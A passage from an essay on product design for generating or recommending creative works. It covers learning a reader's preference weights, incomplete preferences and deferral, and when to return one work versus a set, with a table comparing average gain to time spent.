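A product can also learn a reader's weights from earlier choices. A reader who prefers A to B seems to give originality more weight than coherence. This also returns to a scalar score, but only to predict what one reader will prefer.

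The method goes wrong if it takes a reader's hesitation between two works to mean they are equally good. A reader with no preference between A and B would seem to give originality a weight of 0.5, but having no preference between A+ and B would imply a weight of about 0.46. No single weight fits both answers, even though the small-improvement argument leads us to expect them. The software should allow a range of weights and drop only the works that lose at every weight in the range.

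The software should also let people decline to choose, because a forced choice between A and B may teach it a preference they don't have. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods in which some people had to choose and others could pay a small cost to defer. Those who could defer generally chose more consistently when they did choose. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

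Complete rankings may still describe many people well. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), 138 people chose from 50 menus drawn from six popular consumer goods. Rankings, often with ties, explained the behaviour of up to 72% of participants well. Six familiar products are much easier to rank than a set of new stories, so this is weaker evidence about taste in fiction than about taste in consumer goods.

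### When to return only one

Each work added to the set takes about as much effort to look at as the last, but the added benefit shrinks quickly. The table shows how much more a reader enjoys their favourite, on average, than a work taken at random. It assumes that the reader's enjoyment varies from work to work with a standard deviation of one point, that the works are equally promising beforehand, that the reader always recognises the favourite, and that a story takes two minutes to read and an image five seconds to view.

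| Works shown | Average gain in points | Time for stories | Time for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 5 | 1.16 | 10 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 20 | 1.87 | 40 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 100 | 2.51 | 200 minutes | about 8 minutes |

A set is usually better for a book cover or a logo, because twenty images are easy to look through and the chosen one will be in use for years. A single work is better for a bedtime story, because reading five stories to find the best one would take too long. One story is also better when the request already settles the kind of work, when the product has information about the reader's taste, or when a disappointing result matters little because the reader can ask again. Some philosophers hold that taking what is good enough can be justified in itself, even when something better is available.

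In QDHF's user study, most people preferred the more varied grids of images, but they compared whole grids and didn't choose a picture to keep, so the study doesn't show whether a varied set serves people better. A direct test would give some readers one story and others a choice of five, then ask everyone how much they liked the story they ended up with and whether the time was well spent.

A product can often avoid the decision by returning one work and letting users reach the rest of the archive through a button marked "something different". After A, that button should bring up B or C rather than E, even though E has the second-highest weighted score.
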